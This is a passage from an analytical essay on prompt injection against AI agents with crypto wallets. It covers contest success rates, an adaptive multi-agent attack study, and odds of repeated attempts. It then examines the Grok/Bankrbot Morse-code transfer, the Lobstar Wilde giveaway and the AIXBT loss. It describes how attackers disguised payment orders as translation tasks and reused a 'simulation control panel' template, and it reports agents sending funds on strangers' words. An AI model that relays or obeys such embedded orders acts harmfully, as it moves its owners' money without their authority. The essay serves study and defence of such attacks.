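Models have become much more resistant to prompt injection since these contests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt on the 2025 contest's attacks and close to zero for 100. Anthropic calls its later Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the attacks from the 2026 contest. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Which of these figures applies to a reply on X depends partly on whether the owner's software passes the reply to the model as a user message or as fetched data.

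Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that attacks from Gray Swan's arena now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To test whether such low rates mean that the problem is nearly solved, the team built an attacker that could adapt, because the replayed attacks had been written for older models.

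The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and looked at each other's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, an ordinary assistant was doing a task such as booking a tutoring session. The attackers inserted text into the result of the assistant's last tool call to try to make it call an unrelated tool with exactly the right details, for example to record a particular blood pressure. They had up to 320 attempts per scenario.

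Attacks generated by Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon itself in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 by the end. They succeeded against the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each withstood the attacks in only one scenario. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon withstood every attack for 150 attempts. A model's score can therefore fall because the attacker is better, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

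The experiment favoured the attackers in some ways. Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's defences outside the model. They also gave the attackers a score after each attempt, whereas a stranger on X sees only what the agent posts or pays. The requested actions were harmless, and a model might be more suspicious of a request to send its owner's money away. I would still give this study more weight than the near-perfect scores, because a real thief can also adapt their attacks.

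The choice of model also matters, since many owners use cheaper or older ones. *INFUSE* (2026) tested indirect injection on a range of mostly older models and found an average success rate of 19.6%. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). Results also vary with the task. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack had a 17.8% chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 200.

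### How small chances add up

An agent that answers the public faces many attempts, and the owner loses money if one of them works. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with chance p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. One attempt fails with chance 1−p, and n attempts all fail with chance (1−p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

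1 − (1−p)^n.

The formula gives about 62% for p = 0.2% and n = 482, which are roughly the figures from Freysa's first contest. The table applies it to that rate and to some of the published rates.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, indirect) | 25% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% (Opus 4.5, 2026 contest) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.2% (one success in 482) | 2% | 18% | 86% |
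| 0.01% (GPT-6 Sol, direct) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If each attempt has a small probability p of succeeding, the chance of a loss reaches one half after about 0.69/p attempts. That is 24 attempts at 2.87% and about 6,900 at 0.01%. Better models therefore give the owner much more time before a loss becomes likely, but a popular account can receive thousands of replies.

The formula can be wrong in either direction because real attempts aren't independent. It exaggerates the danger when some targets are much harder than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The reported rates are probably lower because attackers soon succeeded in the easy scenarios and spent their remaining attempts on the hard ones.

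The same thing happens when nobody knows how vulnerable a particular agent is. Suppose each message has a 0.4% chance of succeeding against half of all agents and no chance against the other half. The average success rate is 0.2%. If every agent had that rate, a randomly chosen agent would have a 62% chance of losing its money within 482 messages. With the split, the chance is 43%, and it can never exceed 50%, however many messages are sent.

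Repeating one message is also less likely to succeed than trying different ones. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured this on a small open model that obeyed the most effective type of attack about half the time. Ten different attacks of that type would have a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 93.6% for sending one of them ten times.

Learning has the opposite effect. Gemini 4 Argon's attackers had 13 successes after 150 attempts and 34 after 320. If their chance of success had stayed the same throughout, they would have had about 26 after 320. With only 100 scenarios, some of that difference could be luck, but the attackers were comparing notes, so one would expect their later attempts to be better.

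People also copy each other's attacks. In the 2026 contest, one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. It told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. The success counts for some models jumped when contestants found templates like this. On X, a successful attack may be visible to everyone, and other agents may run on the same model. One success can therefore raise the chance of the next across many wallets at once, an effect that formulas for a single agent don't capture.

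### What an attempt costs

An attempt pays on average if its chance of success times the prize exceeds its cost. The Block gives the price of the last message in Freysa's first contest as $449.22, about $5 more than Willison does. With the prize at $47,316, the break-even chance was

449.22 / 47,316 ≈ 0.95%.

The lower cap in Act II meant that a $20 message needed only a 0.15% chance of winning the final prize of $12,920 to be worth sending.

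A reply on X is free apart from the time it takes to write. If someone values their time at $20 an hour and spends a minute on a reply, it costs them 33 cents. An attempt on a wallet holding $47,316 therefore breaks even if its chance of success is about 0.0007%, or 1 in 142,000. For a wallet holding $50, the break-even chance is 1 in 150, so an owner can discourage attackers quite effectively by keeping very little money in the agent's wallet. Software that writes the replies lowers the cost of each attempt further. X may suspend the attacker's account, and theft can have legal consequences, but neither acts as a fee that rises with every message.

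Fees also made failed attempts useful to the organizers of Freysa's games, because the money funded the prize and later games. The owner of an agent on X earns nothing from a failed attack and still has to pay for the model to read it.

### Are contestants like ordinary attackers?

Contest results may be a limited guide to what ordinary strangers would do, because contests attract people who are unusually good at attacking agents. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and for each of the four most widely applicable templates, all the attacks came from a single person. One of the leaders of the 2025 contest had 924 "unique breaks", according to Gray Swan. If a unique break means one behaviour on one model, that equals all 44 behaviours on 21 of the 22 models. Most people who reply to a bot on X have neither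 the skill nor the patience for this, and contestants also had permission to attack.

An owner's losses come mainly from skilled attackers, not the average stranger. Wallet balances are public on the blockchain, so anyone can see when an agent holds a lot of money. Such an agent offers a prize much as Freysa did, but without an entry fee, and it will attract some of the same people as well as others who would never enter a contest. The behaviour of ordinary users is probably the better guide to the risk for an agent with $50, since few skilled attackers would bother with it. For one with $50,000, contest results seem more relevant.

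Attackers can also reuse attacks that they lack the skill to write themselves. When Gray Swan replayed the attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the 2026 contest, they worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 44 such attacks.

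## How replies on X moved tokens from Grok's wallet

Grok answers questions from anyone on X. Bankr takes orders on X through an account called Bankrbot, which carries out commands in posts that mention it. Bankr had also created a wallet for Grok's account. In March 2025 and again in May 2026, strangers got Grok to write replies that Bankrbot treated as commands from Grok's account, and cryptocurrency left the wallet. Nobody had offered the money as a prize, unlike in the Freysa contests.

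### The launch of DebtReliefBot

Grok got its own account on X on the evening of 6 March 2025, according to *Grok’s Million Dollar Moment is Loading* by mleejr. The next morning, a user called domin asked it to suggest a name and ticker (a short trading symbol) for a token that Bankrbot could create. ForkLog quotes Grok's answer: "For BankrBot deployment, suggest “DebtReliefBot” as the name and “DRB” as the ticker." Bankrbot then launched a token with that name.

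Grok had only made the suggestion that domin asked for, but its reply contained a name, a ticker and a reference to deployment by Bankrbot, and Bankrbot's model needed little else to request a launch. Peaster (2025) writes in *The Bankr $DRB Surge* that the user deployed the token. But the creator's share of the trading fees went to Grok's wallet, so Bankr's software evidently counted Grok as the creator.

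The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reports that an account then had to hold 5 million of Bankr's own tokens, which Coinlive values at about $1,000, before it could launch a new one. Grok's wallet didn't have enough, so someone from the Bankrbot community sent it the missing tokens, and the launch went ahead. This also suggests that Bankr counted Grok, not domin, as the creator, since otherwise Grok's balance wouldn't have mattered.

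Bankr passes launch requests to Clanker, a program that creates tokens on the Base network. Clanker puts the whole supply of a new token into a trading pool, where people can buy it with ether. Traders pay a fee on each trade, and part of it goes to the token's creator. The fees are paid in both the new token and ether, so Grok's wallet collected DRB as well as ether. mleejr estimated that the wallet held 1.2% of all DRB around the end of March. The fees were presumably the source of the billions of DRB it lost a year later.

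Other users who wanted tokens associated with Grok prompted it into 16 more launches. DRB remained by far the largest. According to Peaster, its market value peaked at $38 million within three days. Coinlive puts the peak above $40 million and reports that the value then settled at around $18 million.

By 13 March the wallet had received more than $500,000 in fees. The Block gives the creator's share as 0.25% of the swap fees, but it probably means 0.25% of the amounts traded. In that case, $500,000 in fees would come from $200 million in trades, which is plausible for a token that had $25 million of trading in a single day. If the share were 0.25% of the swap fees, traders would have had to pay $200 million in fees alone.

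### The first payment to a stranger

On the day of the launch, a user got Grok to send away about 4 ETH of the fees it had just earned. Peaster reports this only briefly and doesn't explain how the user persuaded Grok. As with the much larger payment in 2026, Grok wrote a payment order at a stranger's request, and Bankr carried it out with Grok's wallet.

X builds the time of posting into each post's ID number, so the links in Peaster's article show how quickly this happened. Grok posted about the 4 ETH roughly six and a half hours after suggesting the name DebtReliefBot. A little over three hours later, Bankr's pseudonymous founder, 0xDeployer, announced that Bankr would no longer respond to Grok, to "safeguard Grok's future clanker fees". If the block took effect at once, users had launched all seventeen tokens in under ten hours.

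The founder gave The Block a similar reason the following week: "Grok was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet and safeguard its funds." Both statements are about protecting the money, so Bankr had understood the danger of relayed instructions fourteen months before the larger loss, although the article's headline presents the block as the end of an accidental series of token launches.

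Some later descriptions of the episode omit the 4 ETH. The OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, classes the events as a hazard, meaning they could have led to harm but hadn't. The entry relies on press articles that, by its account, mention no losses. It also says that Grok exploited a loophole to create a wallet on Solana, but Bankr had created the wallet automatically, and the tokens were on Base.

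After the block, Grok could no longer spend the fees through replies on X, but the wallet kept receiving them. On 10 March the Base network's official account celebrated "Grok’s AI-controlled wallet", as ForkLog reports, although by then Bankr was ignoring Grok's commands. Within a month of the launch, the wallet's earnings were approaching $1 million. mleejr observed that only the login details of Grok's X account secured the wallet, though the person who took the tokens in 2026 didn't need them. mleejr also asked whether xAI would protect an account that might one day control a fortune.

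### The transfer of 4 May 2026

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructed the transfer from posts on X and the blockchain record. The sequence below includes some details from other reports.

1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr Club Membership NFT. An NFT (non-fungible token) is a one-of-a-kind token, which some services use as a membership card. This one reportedly gave the wallet access to more of Bankr's functions, including transfers.
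2. A stranger wrote to Grok on X with a message in Morse code, possibly with other tricks to disguise it, and asked for a translation.
3. Grok posted the translation publicly in plain English. The post mentioned Bankrbot and contained an order to send 3 billion DRB.
4. Bankrbot read the post as a command from the account that owned the wallet. It had the transfer signed and sent it to the Base network, which recorded it in block 45,543,997.
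5. The recipient moved the tokens to a second wallet, sold them and deleted the X account within minutes.

The public ledger shows exactly how many tokens moved, but their dollar value is uncertain. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000. The security company SlowMist estimates $174,570, or about $0.000058 per token, according to BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*. Vasileva, in *User just tricked Grok and Bankrbot to send tokens with Morse code*, uses the round figure of $200,000 and adds that DRB traded on extremely thin volumes. Selling 3 billion tokens in such a market pushes down the price, so the recipient may have received less than any of these estimates. The price crashed after the sale and then recovered.

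### What the membership token changed

Most accounts say that the attacker sent the NFT to Grok's wallet to prepare for the theft. These include BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* and Vasileva and AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit*. CryptoSlate instead says that the attacker identified an NFT in the wallet before the incident, which leaves open who sent it. The other reports' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because crypto news sites often repeat the same few posts. For example, John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* attributes the explanation of the NFT to an X user called Jeremybtc. Bankr's statement, as BeInCrypto quotes it, doesn't mention the NFT.

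It is also unclear how much the NFT mattered. In *How Grok got prompt-injected*, an article for the AI testing company Giskard, Rivera Campos (2026) says the NFT gave Grok "Executive" permissions and let it bypass the standard transfer limits. John says only that the wallet's ability to transfer was limited by default. But the same wallet had sent 4 ETH to a stranger in March 2025, when Bankr was still preparing to launch its membership club. Bankr may have restricted transfers after that, in which case the NFT removed a real obstacle. Otherwise, the transfer could have worked without it.

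If the reports are right, the permission system had a basic flaw. Anyone can send tokens to any wallet, so when a service gives extra rights to a token's holders, a stranger can pay to upgrade someone else's wallet and then exploit its new powers. Such services assume that holders wanted the token and probably paid for it, which is reasonable for people who buy a membership. The wallet company imToken compares the NFT to a system pass that unlocked the permissions automatically for as long as the wallet held it.

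Grok's wallet had already gained a permission once by receiving tokens, when a community member sent it the Bankr tokens it needed to launch DRB. The sender wanted to see a token launched and may have meant no harm, but the wallet's permissions still depended on what other people sent it. A service can avoid this by keeping a new permission off until the account's owner logs in and accepts it. Nobody would have accepted it for Grok, because no one at xAI administered the wallet.

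### The deleted message

The stranger's message disappeared along with the account. CryptoSlate couldn't review it, and John says nobody ever recovered the exact text. Vasileva prints a translation, but it came from Grok, which gave it in answer to later questions and said the real wording might have been slightly different. Grok's answer isn't a record of the post, since Grok may have based it on its own earlier reply or on what other users were saying about the incident.

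Grok's version asks for the tokens to go to the writer's own wallet and gives no address. Because Grok posted those words, a literal reading would have sent the tokens from Grok's wallet back to the same wallet, but they went to the stranger. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describes the order as naming a specific wallet, which would explain the result. The other possibility is that Bankrbot used earlier posts in the conversation to work out whose wallet the order meant. In that case, its software had evidence that someone other than Grok wanted the money, and paid that person anyway.

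The Morse code could have helped the attack in several ways, and it is hard to say which were necessary. imToken says that a direct request for the tokens would easily have triggered safety filters, so the attacker disguised it as an ordinary translation task. That is plausible, but the claim doesn't seem to be based on a test of the same request in plain English. The translation task was also a harmless-looking way to get Grok to write a complete payment order in its own post. It also kept the order out of the attacker's message. If Bankrbot had found a readable command there, it should have looked for the tokens in the attacker's wallet.

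A filter for Morse code would be a narrow fix, because a stranger could instead ask a chatbot to translate from a rare language, correct the spelling of a sentence or complete a line of dialogue. Any task could work if its correct answer contains a payment order.

### Both agents did their usual work

Bankr's founder and most of the press call the attack a prompt injection. The term fits Bankrbot, whose model acted on words chosen by someone with no authority over the wallet. It fits Grok less well, because Grok is supposed to take requests from the public, and it provided the translation the stranger asked for. The order inside the message was addressed to Bankrbot, and Grok only had to repeat it.

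In the tests that Gray Swan and Google DeepMind ran, an attack succeeds when the model does something its owner or user didn't want, such as calling an unrelated tool. Grok could have passed by that standard, because it completed its user's task and called no payment tool. Training a chatbot to resist injected instructions doesn't necessarily teach it that a faithful translation can be dangerous when another program reads it.

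Bankrbot also did what its developers had built it to do, which was to turn ordinary sentences into transactions. The winner of the first Freysa contest had to mislead the model about what a tool did, but the order to Bankrbot described the payment accurately. It clearly specified the token and the amount to send, and it came from the account that owned the wallet.

Rivera Campos recommends treating any decoded text as potentially injected before it reaches a component that can act. CryptoSlate suggests that the chatbot's operator could also check the chatbot's replies for strings that look like commands to a tool. To do this, xAI would have had to find out what kinds of sentences other companies' bots on X obey, and it had never asked for a wallet. Bankr was better placed to prevent the transfer because it knew the format of its own commands, knew that Grok's account had a wallet, and had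 already seen a stranger use Grok to move some of the funds out of it.

### What an authenticated account proves

BitcoinWorld reports SlowMist's conclusion that Bankr turned Grok's output directly into a transfer without sufficiently verifying the user's identity or intent. But X had correctly identified Grok's account to Bankr as the one that wrote the post. A stricter check of the same kind, such as a second confirmation from X that Grok had posted the reply, would have given the same result.

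A post's author ID proves which account it came from. To justify a payment, Bankr also had to assume that the account's holder had chosen the words and wanted the payment made. These assumptions are reasonable for most of Bankr's users. Someone who posts a request for Bankrbot to send a friend 0.01 ETH has usually chosen the words, understands them and wants the friend to have the money. The assumptions fail if a thief has the password, or if the person is joking or quoting somebody else, but those cases are uncommon.

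A public chatbot routinely posts replies that don't express what its account holder wants. A stranger decides what each reply is about and often supplies much of its text. xAI holds Grok's account, and its staff don't approve each reply before it appears. Even if the model could be said to want something, Grok's translation would not be evidence of it, because a translator doesn't endorse every sentence they translate.

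If a bank customer's interpreter says in English, "Please send all my savings to this account," the clerk knows not to take the money from the interpreter's savings, even if the interpreter has an account at the same branch and the clerk recognises them. The customer is standing at the counter, and everyone understands what interpreters do. A program that looks only at the text of a post and the ID of its author, as the code in Privy's guide does, has no sign that the author is relaying someone else's words.

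Computer security has long called this kind of failure a confused deputy: a user gets a program to use authority that the user lacks. Grok's account was the deputy. Bankr had assigned it a wallet, and it exercised its authority over that wallet whenever its replies contained a valid command. Grok could do this without any information in its context about the wallet or what Bankrbot would do with the reply.

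After the transfer, Bankr said that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet", and that it neither had custody of the wallet nor held its keys. BitcoinWorld, summarising SlowMist, calls it a custodial wallet generated by Bankr. Bankr knows its own system better than outside analysts do, but it has an interest in saying that it wasn't holding the money. Bankr's description is compatible with the arrangement in Privy's guide, where a separate wallet service does the signing.

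Bankr's explanation also implies that the attacker needed more control than they did. The attacker never took over Grok's account and couldn't have changed its password or deleted its posts. They only had to get Grok to publish one sentence. Rivera Campos more accurately says that whoever could influence Grok's activity on X effectively controlled the wallet. That group includes everyone who can write to Grok.

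### How the block disappeared

Bankr's software should have ignored Grok's reply. An earlier version had a rule to do so, hardcoded in ordinary software so that no message to the model could override it. The rule was meant to prevent chains of prompt injection from one language model to another, according to an explanation by 0xDeployer reported by CryptoSlate and BeInCrypto. The developers didn't carry the rule over when they completely rewrote the agent.

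This is a common way for software to lose a protection. Developers start a rewrite from a list of what the program should do, and it's easy to leave out a rule that makes it do nothing in one special case. Users don't complain about the missing rule, because everything they try still works. Developers usually guard against this with an automated test run on every new version. Here the test could have simulated a post from Grok's account containing a payment order, then checked that no money had moved.

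The founder's explanation, as reported, includes no date for the rewrite, so the wallet may have been exposed for days or months before 4 May. It is also unclear whether the attacker knew the block was gone or just tried the old method. An attempt cost almost nothing apart from the NFT, if the attacker supplied it.

There is some reason to believe this explanation, because it comes from the person responsible for the mistake and makes Bankr look careless. It also fits Bankr's announcement of such a block in March 2025. SlowMist's diagnosis of a flawed trust model is compatible with it. The flaw had existed since the first launch, and for a while one rule in the code prevented people from exploiting it through Grok.

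### The money that came back

Bankr's founder, 0xDeployer, said that the attacker had returned 80% of the funds and that Bankr would discuss the other 20% with the DRB community. AMBCrypto and BitcoinWorld put the returned share at 80% to 88%, and Vasileva says Grok's wallet received everything back. The founder's figure is the best available because Bankr was directly involved, but AMBCrypto noted at the time that official statements hadn't fully verified the details.

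Some of the disagreement may arise because the attacker took DRB but repaid in ether and USDC, a dollar stablecoin, so the percentage repaid depends on the price used for DRB. A repayment of $140,000 would be 80% of SlowMist's $174,570, but 88% of a loss valued at $159,000, which is also within the reported range.

The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, disputed the impression that the attacker had cooperated willingly. According to BeInCrypto, the group called the case outright theft and said that the offer to return 80% came only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details. Rivera Campos also says that the money came back after the community identified the attacker. Other owners can therefore infer little about their own chances of recovery, since this attacker had left traces that people could follow and a community of token holders had a reason to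 do so.

The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* classes the loss as an incident, a more serious category than the hazard of the year before. It is not obvious who bore the loss. xAI had never asked for the tokens, and the AI Incident Database lists DRB holders among those harmed. Anyone who sold DRB during the crash got a worse price, and the repayment to Grok's wallet did not compensate them.

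### What Bankr changed

Bankr restored the block on Grok's account in a stricter form. It also pointed the owners of agent wallets to three optional controls. One accepts an API key (a password that software uses to reach a service) only from approved internet addresses, another limits what each key may do, and the third stops Bankr from acting on an account's replies on X. BeInCrypto says Bankr introduced these controls after the transfer, but CryptoSlate reports that the founder said they were already available.

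The two restrictions on API keys wouldn't have stopped this attack, since the order arrived through a public reply. The switch would have, but only if someone in charge of Grok's account had known about the wallet and turned the function off. Stronger remedies, such as spending caps and recipient allowlists, also work only if somebody sets them. Optional controls suit an owner who deliberately connected an agent to Bankr, but they do much less for an account that received its wallet automatically. It would be safer to leave payments by reply switched off for such an account until the owner enables them.

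The renewed block protects Grok's account, but any other chatbot on X that answers strangers and has a Bankr wallet could relay an order in the same way. Bankr could refuse commands from every automated account, but it now recruits agents as customers, and some of them are supposed to trade and pay through posts. Bankr therefore has to distinguish an agent's own decisions from sentences that a stranger got the agent to post, and both carry the same author ID. Fourteen more Bankr wallets lost money before the end of the month, though the cause is disputed.

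## Lobstar Wilde, AIXBT and fourteen Bankr wallets: losses with disputed causes

The order that moved the tokens in the Grok transfer of 4 May 2026 was a public post, but three other losses are harder to explain. Journalists, researchers or security experts have blamed each on a stranger tricking an AI agent, but the owners of two of the agents gave other explanations, and the cause of the third loss is still unknown. In each case, the agent might have acted on a stranger's words, made an unprompted mistake, or played no real part because an intruder had got into the system behind it. The cause matters to other owners because even a model that resists all manipulation can't stop an intruder from using a stolen password.

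### Lobstar Wilde's gift

Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, built an agent called Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. In February 2026 he gave it an X account, access to trading services and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana network. Strangers soon created a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR. They directed the token's trading fees to the agent's wallet and gave the agent 5% of the supply.

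A user called treasure David then told the agent that an uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent sent everything it had, about 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) explained that the agent already had a habit of giving money away. After reading Georges Bataille's *The Accursed Share*, about the need to squander excess wealth, it began looking for people begging in its replies. It would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send the tokens to one of them, and quote that person's post with an aloof remark.

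Whether the agent was allowed to do this depends on what Pash had told it. ForkLog and HODL FM report that its task was to turn the $50,000 into $1 million, and an agent with only that goal shouldn't give money to strangers. But Pash says he told the agent to be itself, have fun and do whatever it wanted. He also knew about the gifts and found them funny. Shortly before the large transfer, he told the agent to keep doing what it had been doing. A small gift was therefore probably within its authority.

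The stranger's message caused a payment in the sense that the agent wouldn't have chosen this recipient without it. But the message only gave the agent a silly reason to do something it was already doing for other people. As ForkLog quotes it, the message contained no fake system output or false description of a tool. The stranger asked for $320, so the request doesn't explain why the gift was more than a thousand times larger.

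### Why the amount was wrong

Pash traces the error to a crash. OpenClaw keeps the recent conversation in the model's context and stores longer-term notes in files, which it adds to the system prompt at the start of each session. When a conversation gets too long, the software first prompts the model to save anything important to the files, then replaces the older messages with a summary. This time the conversation contained a tool call with a name longer than 200 characters. The model provider rejected every request that included it, so the model could neither save its notes nor write a summary. Pash had to start a new session.

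The new session had the agent's personality and notes, but the agent had never written down that it owned a large gift of LOBSTAR. Pash told it to catch up by reading the old conversations, which showed its habit of giving but not its balance. When it answered the post about tetanus, it bought about $300 worth of tokens and only then checked its balance, which was 52 million tokens. The agent assumed it had just bought all of them and sent them.

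This explanation is specific, and it accounts for why the agent sent its entire stock, the oddest fact about the transfer. As a rough comparison, earlier gifts in response to similar pleas had cost the wallet only a few hundred dollars before the crash. Part of the story can be checked on the ledger, where a purchase of about $300 should appear shortly before the transfer. Pash's account of the lost session fits less well. He says the knowledge of the gifted tokens was in a session the agent could no longer load, but the agent had just read transcripts of the old conversations. It may have skipped the relevant part, or read it and failed to use it.

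Another explanation is that the agent meant to send about 52,000 tokens and sent 1,000 times too many. At the prices implied by the published valuations, $320 would have bought between 38,000 and 67,000 tokens, so 52,000 is a plausible gift. However, such an error would have matched the agent's whole balance only by coincidence. Someone may have worked out the 52,000 figure by dividing the amount sent by 1,000.

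Several summaries get the event wrong in other ways. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, attributes the loss to a misreading of the request, although by Pash's account the agent understood the request and bought roughly the right amount. Marino and Juels write that the agent meant to tip someone $100 in SOL and that its mistake raised the price of SOL by 32%. The tokens were LOBSTAR, and a jump of that size is far more likely in a new joke token than in SOL, the main currency of a large network. The agent's own post was also wrong. According to SolanaFloor, it said it had tried to send a beggar $4, apparently confusing dollars with SOL.

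### What 52 million tokens were worth

ForkLog values the gift at about $250,000, SolanaFloor at $441,000 and Pash at $450,000. The recipient sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes, reportedly for around $40,000.

The larger figures are paper values at the latest price, like those for Truth Terminal's holdings. How far a quick sale falls short of such a figure depends on the trading pool, which holds some of the token and some of an established currency. In the most common design, the product of the two amounts stays constant during a trade, so each token sold lowers the price of the next. If V is the paper value of the tokens on sale and y is the value of the established currency in the pool, the seller receives an amount P given by

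1/P = 1/V + 1/y.

P can never exceed y, because a seller can't take out more than the pool contains. With V = $441,000 and P = $40,000, y is about $44,000. If the paper value had been $250,000 with the same $44,000 in the pool, the seller would have received about $37,400. The difference of almost $200,000 between the published valuations therefore changes the cash received by less than $3,000. The $44,000 is only a rough estimate, because the real sale may have involved several pools or steps, and other people were trading at the same time.

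The price recovered afterwards, and SolanaFloor later valued the same number of tokens at almost $550,000. The recipient might not have made that much by waiting, because selling all the tokens would have pushed the price down again.

Pash's loss is also smaller than his headline suggests. Apart from the $300 purchase, the tokens were a gift from strangers. The publicity led to more trading, and the fees went to the agent's wallet, which held more than $300,000 by the end of the day.

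### The suspicion of a stunt

An accident that leaves its victim richer raises the suspicion that someone staged it. The post about the mistake had 600,000 impressions, and the agent gained thousands of followers. One reader commented under Pash's article that Pash seemed to be creating another "playbook" for crypto scams. The reader objected to the whole arrangement of agent, token and publicity, but didn't say that Pash had faked the error.

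Pash could easily have faked the mistake by telling the agent to send everything, and the ledger and the public posts would have looked the same. The fees also gave him a motive, at least in hindsight. But he could hardly have known that the price would recover within an hour instead of collapsing after a large sale. His explanation also makes him look careless, because he admits he understood how a reset affects the agent's memory and overlooked the danger anyway. An honest mistake seems more likely, but the evidence for it comes mostly from Pash and from logs on his own machine.

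### AIXBT: two stories from the same project

AIXBT is an agent that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets. On 18 March 2025 it lost 55.5 ETH, worth a little over $100,000. The money was in a wallet connected to Simulacrum, a service that lets an account send tips by posting on X. As with Bankr, a suitable post from the agent's account was enough to make a payment.

The agent's account soon posted that it had been "baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon" and had learned a hard lesson about automating large transactions. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* notes that the account also put the loss at only 30 ETH.

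The agent's maintainer, who uses the name rxbt or 0rxbt, contradicted it, saying that nobody had manipulated the agent. The maintainer said an intruder had got into a secure dashboard for controlling the agent and queued two malicious replies, which led to the payment. The account then changed its story to one consistent with the maintainer's and promised "improved security after server migration".

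The first post, which sounds like a confession, may only repeat what other users were saying, as may Grok's later version of the deleted Morse code message. The account gave the wrong figure for the loss, which suggests the model wasn't working from a record of the payment.

The maintainer was in a better position to know the cause, but had a reason to blame an intruder, because an agent that anyone can talk out of $100,000 is hard to sell. AIXBT's token also fell by more than 21% that day, which gave the project a reason to reassure people quickly. The team's actions do fit the maintainer's explanation. It paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys, which it would have had less reason to do if it believed a post had fooled the model. Intrusion is therefore the more probable cause, although the maintainer's account lacks the technical detail outsiders would need to check it.

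### How "replies" became "prompts"

The maintainer said that the intruder had queued two *replies*, which most naturally means posts for the agent's account to publish. On that reading, Simulacrum would have treated the posts as payment orders from AIXBT, and the model need not have read them. Many later summaries described the replies as prompts, which are messages that a model reads and acts on.

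The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) gives both explanations for the loss. The headline attributes it to unauthorised access to the dashboard. According to the summary below the headline, the maintainer said the attacker got in through "malicious prompting", which is nearly the opposite of the maintainer's quoted statement. The article then suggests that someone coaxed the agent through a series of posts. It also describes the "simu wallet" as a simulation wallet for model portfolios, so a reader might think the money wasn't real.

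The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* says that the intruder queued "two fraudulent prompts" telling the agent to transfer the funds. Its only source is a news article. The OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) mentions the dashboard breach in its title, but its text says that malicious prompts triggered the transfer. In a later scholarly paper, Marino and Juels leave out the dashboard and say that AIXBT "fell victim to a command injection attack".

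The maintainer's words could also mean that the intruder queued fake incoming messages for the model to answer, in which case "prompts" would be accurate. The model would then have acted on an attacker's text, but the attacker would still have needed access to the dashboard to deliver it, so someone who could only reply on X couldn't have used this method. An owner who read only that malicious prompts caused AIXBT's loss might revise the system prompt and leave the dashboard's login unchanged.

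### Fourteen Bankr wallets

On 19 May 2026, fifteen days after the Grok transfer, Bankr found that someone had gained access to 14 of its users' wallets. It halted transactions and promised to repay the victims in full, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. AMBCrypto's *Bankr attack raises alarm after hackers access 14 crypto wallets* (2026) puts the losses at $150,000.

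Yu Xian, the founder of SlowMist, blamed persuasion in two comments quoted by AMBCrypto. In one, Yu states as fact that the attacker exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot to get transactions signed. The other begins "It seems like" and compares the case to the earlier theft from Grok's wallet. The article gives no evidence for either comment.

The theory doesn't explain how orders posted by Grok could drain 14 other wallets, since they should move money only from Grok's own. The attacker would have needed another flaw that let Grok's posts count as orders from those wallets' owners, or would have had to trick the owners' accounts one by one. Bankr had also restored its block on Grok after the transfer of 4 May, so if the attacker did use Grok, the block must have failed again within two weeks.

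The security company Halborn has suggested that the problem was how the wallets' keys were held instead. Some of Bankr's advice supports this explanation. Bankr told victims to abandon the affected wallets and create new ones, because the attacker might have their private keys or seed phrases (lists of words that can recover a wallet's keys). If someone had only fooled Bankrbot, the wallets would have been safe again once Bankr fixed the bot. But a company may give this advice as a precaution during an attack. Bankr's agent also answers users on X, so a reply from its account isn't necessarily a statement by its staff.

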